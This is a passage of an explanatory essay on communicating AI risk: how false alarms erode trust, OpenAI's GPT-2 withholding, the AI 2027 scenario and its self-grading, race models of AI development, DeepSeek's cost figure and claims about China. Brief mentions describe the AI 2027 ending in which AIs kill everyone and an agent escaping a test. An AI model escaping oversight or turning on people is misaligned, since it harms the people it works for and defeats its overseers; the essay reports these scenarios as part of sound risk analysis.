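Trust increased as false alarms became rarer, even when the aid was missing most of the frosts. A participant who always followed the 20% aid would have finished with $15,000, and one who always followed the 40% aid with nothing. The aid with the highest average trust rating therefore gave the worst advice. But participants followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings, not at the one they trusted most, and they made their worst decisions at the setting with the most false alarms.

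Some participants also saw the probability of frost each night. When the aid's threshold was 20%, seeing this probability made them follow the advice more and make better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30%, which reduced false alarms, had no significant effect on either. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, therefore recommend adding a probability to a warning.

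This result favours saying how likely a danger is over only warning about it. But in earlier experiments, LeClerc had found the opposite for unlikely events. When the chance of frost was between about 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, participants who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. So if someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, giving that number may persuade fewer people than a warning without it. She would also have to explain why a 10% chance is worth acting on.

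### Why the results differ

The burden of obeying a warning doesn't explain why false alarms seem to matter more for tornadoes than for hurricanes. If it did, people should tire of hurricane warnings first, because leaving town is far more burdensome than going down to the cellar.

A better explanation is that people can check a hurricane warning for themselves. They watch the storm approach for days on television, and afterwards they can see that it hit the next state. A tornado warning gives people minutes, and Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells them afterwards whether it was a false alarm or why. The studies also covered very different numbers of warnings. The residents in Dow's study had experienced two evacuations in one summer, whereas the casualty study covered 19 years, and the students in LeClerc's study saw the result of their choice 60 times.

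Warnings about AI resemble both in some ways. People have time to look for a second opinion, as they do with a hurricane, but few can judge the danger for themselves. The outcome may take years to arrive, and people may then disagree about whether it matches the warning. So many companies, campaigners and researchers issue these warnings that listeners could easily confuse them, as in the example of the two critics.

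### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

People who distrust warnings from AI companies often bring up GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI supposedly called "too dangerous to release". That phrase comes from news coverage, such as the Guardian's headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". It does not appear in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

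OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The dangers it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

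OpenAI first published a version that MIT Technology Review said was 8% of the full model's size. In May 2019 it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and look for misuse after each one. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the report OpenAI wrote partway through the staged release. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, although its research partners confirmed that the output could be as credible as New York Times articles. Five other groups had already reproduced the full model. OpenAI released it in November 2019.

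OpenAI did not predict that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage, so its warning was not a false alarm. Its concern about language models in general was sound, since the International Scientific Report in 2025 listed scams and fabricated content among the harms already happening. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model at the time, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. The precaution was also fairly minor, as it delayed a research model by nine months.

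People who know only the headline about GPT-2 will not have seen OpenAI's careful wording. They will count GPT-2 as a failed prediction of disaster, and may take the next company that holds back a model less seriously. Other people's exaggeration can thus give a speaker a record of false alarms.

### AI 2027 and its dates

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a much bolder warning. It describes month by month how AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was its lead author, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland.

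In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario and was worried about the subject. This shows that the scenario got attention at the top of the US government, but not that its date influenced any decision.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team told readers at the launch, "We are highly uncertain, of course", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, and that they chose detail knowing that vague statements are more likely to be true. A story with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has only about a 12% chance of being right in every one. The team wanted something concrete enough to discuss and check, but most people will remember the one date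 in the title.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened so far. They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Some of the details:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
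| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

People who grade their own predictions may be tempted to be generous, but these two authors chose the less flattering average. They decided against counting each prediction equally, which would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published in 2025. AI's progress on METR's time horizon was 66% as fast as the curve in that graph, but 104% as fast as a central curve from their model without the error. A critic would have called the forecast badly wrong using the published graph but right using the corrected curve. In a later comment on Second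 Thoughts, one of the authors said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By the time they made this estimate, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

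The later dates confused people, including the journalists whose errors the AI Futures Project complained about. A new date of 2029 looks like an admission of failure to someone who took the title as a firm prediction, but like an adjustment of a year or two to someone who knew the authors had always been unsure. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but if the public treats each change as a retraction, those who update honestly will look worse than those who never mention the subject again.

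It is also too early to call *AI 2027* a false alarm, since 2027 has not begun. A critic forecasts the opposite in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicting that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way.

### Whether missed AI forecasts have cost trust

Many AI forecasts have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* scores several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it calls mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, but none did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much after overestimating that year's progress,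 although some individuals should.

These failed predictions have not stopped people from worrying. In YouGov's polls, American liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023. But AI also became much more capable in those years, and the worry might have grown faster without the failed predictions.

To measure the loss directly, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after a forecast fails. *AI 2027* is a good test case. Pollsters could ask people now whether they have heard of the scenario, how far they trust its authors and whether they would support a precaution the authors recommend, then repeat the questions in January 2028. If the predicted events had not happened and trust had fallen only among people who knew the scenario, the failed forecast would be the likely reason. They should also ask about other people who warn about AI, to see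 whether trust in them falls too.

### When a warning has not really failed

A stated probability can be right even if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date, another gives 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the date passes without a catastrophe, she should lower her confidence in the first forecaster only from 50% to about 48%. If he had said 90%, she should lower it to about 9%. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence therefore risk losing much more credibility.

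This defence gets weaker each time a forecaster uses it. If he gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 30% chance and none of them happens, he was either very unlucky or wrong, because the chance of that is under 3% if his numbers are right. Extinction is an exception, because nobody would survive to record a correct warning. Any living audience will have heard only false alarms about it, from good and bad forecasters alike. People who warn of extinction can still earn trust by predicting earlier events that others can check, as *AI 2027* did.

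People can also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that the programs would fail on 1 January 2000, when "00" could mean 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. But the faults were real. One that engineers missed in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome. The warning was justified, although some people exaggerated it. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

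The same could happen to the first critic in the opening example. If developers act on all 36 of her warnings and their precautions prevent 80% of the accidents, fewer than two of the 9 dangerous releases will cause an accident. People who judge her by the accidents will conclude that she is right only 5% of the time and will stop listening to her, even though her warnings were worth acting on. Developers could protect her reputation by publishing what they found and fixed.

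False reassurance damages trust as well. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), cited by Lim and colleagues, found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. In Cumbria, farmers lost confidence in scientists who had told them that the restrictions on their sheep would soon end.

Mackie (2016), in *Deaf Ears*, describes how the fear of tiring the public can lead emergency agencies to delay flood or bushfire warnings or play down the danger. An AI critic could make the same mistake. Suppose she becomes so careful to avoid false alarms that she warns about only 10% of the safe releases and 50% of the dangerous ones. Her record looks better, because a release she warns about now has a 36% chance of being dangerous instead of 25%, but she misses five of the ten dangerous releases instead of one.

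## When claims about rivals' AI speed up a race

A developer who learns that a competitor is close behind may cut safety tests short to stay ahead. If that happens often, accurate information about AI could make AI more dangerous. Game theorists have studied this problem with mathematical models of technology races, but their answers depend heavily on the assumptions. False claims about a rival have also sped up races in the past.

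### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
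4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only as much as it would from one extra point of skill on a ten-point scale. If µ is 0.5, dropping every precaution matters more than any difference in skill.

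A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. It keeps lowering the level until the two effects balance. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, so the loss is ε/*n*. These are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

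The table gives the results for all three cases, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second team. If a formula gives a safety level above 1, the team takes every precaution. If a formula gives a negative chance of disaster, the chance is zero.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
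| Its own capability | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)*K*) if µ < *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)); if µ > *e*, add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) |

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know neither team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams know both numbers, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, a leader who knew this could take every precaution, and the chance would fall from 25% to zero. Knowing both capabilities therefore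 lowers the risk when the teams are far apart but raises it when they are close, and in this example the increase is larger on average.

The table below adds two other cases.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

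Going from two teams to five adds far more danger than giving two teams full knowledge of each other. In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge. Ignorance is safest or tied for safest throughout. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state in 2013, because teams knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests every few weeks, so ignorance is no longer an option and the choice is between partial and full knowledge.

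### When luck matters

The highest score always wins in that model, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption for a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). They call *m* the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. The older model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

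In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9, knowing both states' capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even a leader with a close rival takes more care. Weak states that can see they are far behind also have less reason to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If they are right, publishing capabilities does the most harm when the technology is most powerful. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Developers can predict fairly well how much more computing power will improve a model, which suggests a high value, but the leading companies overtake one another so often that luck may still matter a good deal.

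Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, research by Stafford and others also shows that a larger gap between rivals increases the danger when hostility is high, which is the opposite of the result in the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4.

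### What would have to be true of AI developers

In all of these models, the first to finish wins a large prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line, because discoveries spread so fast that a lead brings little lasting advantage. They concede that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one, but only if its improvements kept accelerating, which they doubt. Many people at the leading companies believe that self-improving AI could produce such a lead, and a company that expects a large prize will race for it even if the prize doesn't exist.

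Another assumption in the models is that safety always slows a team down. That is true of a month spent testing before release, but less true of computer security, which protects the company's lead as well as protecting the public from a stolen model.

In the basic versions, only the winner's precautions matter, but in reality companies that are behind also test and release models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included the loser's precautions, the danger increased, because each state bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

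Neither model includes regulators, courts or customers. If a law required a safety level of at least 0.8, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20%, whatever the teams knew about one another. The law would have to cover every team, though, because an exempt team might win.

There is some evidence that real people respond to rivals in a similar way to the players in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more at first, but it added to a risk borne only by the player who chose it. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's choices helped explain unsafe behaviour, which appetite for risk alone could not explain. The participants were not running AI companies, and they might have chosen differently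 if the risk had fallen on everyone.

Finally, the teams in these models may be ignorant, but nobody deceives them. In a race, exaggerating a rival's capability is more dangerous than understating it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and wrongly believes that its rival has 1.2, when the true figure is 0.4. The leader will cut its safety level to 0.3, which creates a 70% chance of disaster. If it had known the truth, the chance would have been zero. The opposite mistake can reduce the danger. If the rival has 1.2 but the leader thinks it has 0.4, the leader takes every precaution and scores 0.5. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%, compared with 70% if the leader had known the truth.

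### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

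Khrushchev had hoped that the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind, stop competing and give in to his demands. Instead, they built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented the race by revealing his capabilities in a way that others could verify. But that would have meant admitting how few missiles he had, so the Soviet Union, which was best placed to correct the mistake, had a strong reason not to.

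By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, most of them added after the 1961 correction, when officials knew there had been no gap. The false belief was not the only cause, and hostility between the two countries would have produced a large arsenal anyway. But a mistaken estimate can start programmes that are hard to cancel later. The atomic bomb had a similar history. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build it, kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight, according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

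True information also sped up a race in the same years. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the first American satellite went up four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the effects in the model can happen, but not how often.

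### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published a technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. Training took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the company put at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. In the same paragraph, it explained that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

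On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee at Reuters. AFP reported, in a story carried by Channels TV (*Nvidia loses nearly 600bn in value as Chinese AI firm jolts shares*, 2025), that DeepSeek had spent "only $5.6 million developing its model" and called this "peanuts" next to the billions that American companies had put into AI. Kahn (2025), in Fortune, more cautiously described DeepSeek's models as "trained at a fraction of the cost" of the best American ones.

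AFP's version contained two mistakes. It presented the cost of one training run as the cost of developing the model, and then compared that figure with what whole companies spend on research, chips and data centres. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave figures that allow a fairer comparison. The table shows them beside DeepSeek's.

| Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|
| $5.576 million | The final training of DeepSeek-V3, at an assumed rental price |
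| A few tens of millions of dollars | The training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| About $1 billion | The 50,000 advanced chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned |

When single training runs are compared, V3 was perhaps five or ten times cheaper, not hundreds of times. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei considered even that normal, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was newer and, in his view, somewhat weaker than the models it was compared with. His company competes with DeepSeek, so readers had reason to be wary of his account. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), by a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, supports part of his account but does not confirm his claims about cost. V3 divides its work among many smaller specialised networks, a design Google had used in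 2020, so the architecture at least was not a sudden breakthrough.

According to The Nightly's *DeepSeek*, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein immediately asked whether the figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had said in its report a month earlier that it did. The figure kept circulating without that qualification. In August 2025, the technical survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* still compared $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

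People used DeepSeek's success to support opposite policies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and critics of these export controls argued that they had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models. Amodei had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier and now thought them even more important. He argued that companies that learn to train models more cheaply spend the savings on more powerful models instead of buying fewer chips, so each chip becomes more valuable. He also argued that the controls were meant to keep China from acquiring millions of chips, so its having tens of thousands did not show that they had failed.

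The correct figure weakens the claim that chips no longer matter, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If costs keep falling fourfold a year and China has a twentieth of America's chips, China would reach any given level of AI about two years after the United States. People who think two years would decide a war or give researchers time to make AI safe will want the export controls, but those who expect American companies to spend that time racing each other may not.

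David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also used DeepSeek as an argument for loosening rules at home. He said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required safety reports from developers. But Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, a week before the panic on Wall Street, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision that had already been made.

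### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Claims about China have become a standard argument for moving fast on AI, used both to oppose state laws such as SB 1047 and in military policy. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has the power to make the choice described in the race models, and here he makes it openly.

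A made-up example shows when it matters whether such claims are true. Suppose restraint by both countries is worth 3 to each, a race between them is worth 1 to each, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a claim about China's intentions doesn't change either country's best choice. But if racing alone is worth only 2, because accidents happen and discoveries leak to the rival, each country should hold back as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In that case, a false claim that China is racing could start a race.

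*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the first view to advocates of racing and rejects it, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. According to the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, these advocates more often say that China would race whatever the United States did. If that is true, American restraint gains little, so their argument depends on what China is actually doing.

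Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing towards AGI and that China has other priorities. One of his co-authors presents the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do.

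The same article acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, but argues that these companies spend far less than American ones. It notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because Alibaba is far richer than Zhipu, and DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with much less money.

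In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, by contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between the two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be partly right, because China can compete with the United States in chips, weapons and exports without trying to build a superintelligence first. American officials often move from the claim that China is competing in these areas, for which there is plenty of evidence, to the claim that it is trying to build a superintelligence first, for which there is little.

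Published plans are weak evidence about secret projects. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps did not show, and it would not have announced this work in a five-year plan. A project on the scale of the largest American data centres would be harder to hide because it would need enormous amounts of power and chips. The public evidence does not prove that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, and an official who treats this claim as established is exaggerating.

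Sam Altman seems to have made the claim to raise money. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This resembles the missile gap, except that the exaggeration came from the country that feared falling behind.

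Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could make itself true. There is a little evidence of how that might happen. In 2025 the White House declared in the first line of a published plan that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but it describes how each government's claims about the race also reach the other country's cautious officials, which the models leave out.

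### Telling the public without telling rivals

The public needs to know what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and what precautions developers take. A rival can use some of this information, but it gains most from knowing how a system works and how far ahead its developer is. Advocates of openness and of secrecy both tend not to distinguish between these kinds of information.

Companies can try to keep their methods secret, but competitors can learn a good deal from their products. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach succeeded, as Arbel and Tokson point out, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also report that Anthropic found Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which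 they could use to train their own models. Neither event required customers to read a public debate about AI.

Facts about safety are easier to separate from facts about method. An incident report can describe an agent's escape from a test and identify the safeguard that failed without explaining how to train the agent. Safety information can still affect a race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a country that expects its rival to neglect safety becomes less careful itself. Proof that the rival was taking precautions could have the opposite effect, which is one reason for inspections that both sides trust.

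A company can also report confidentially to a regulator or an independent auditor. Competitors then don't learn from the report that the race is close, but someone outside the company can still insist on precautions. However, the public has to trust the regulator, and voters can't object to a danger they never hear about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Confidential reports would work best for details such as unreleased capabilities, alongside a public summary of the dangers and the company's response.

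Governments could instead deliberately share information with a rival. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not use it for weapons. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two countries, so both would need a fairly accurate idea of who was ahead and by how much.

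In the race models, the danger comes mainly from what competitors learn about each other, most of which they learn from product releases, published research and their own tests. A journalist who accurately describes a released model adds little to what a rival's engineers can learn by using it. But a minister who reads that China can build the same model for $5.6 million has no similar way to check the claim.
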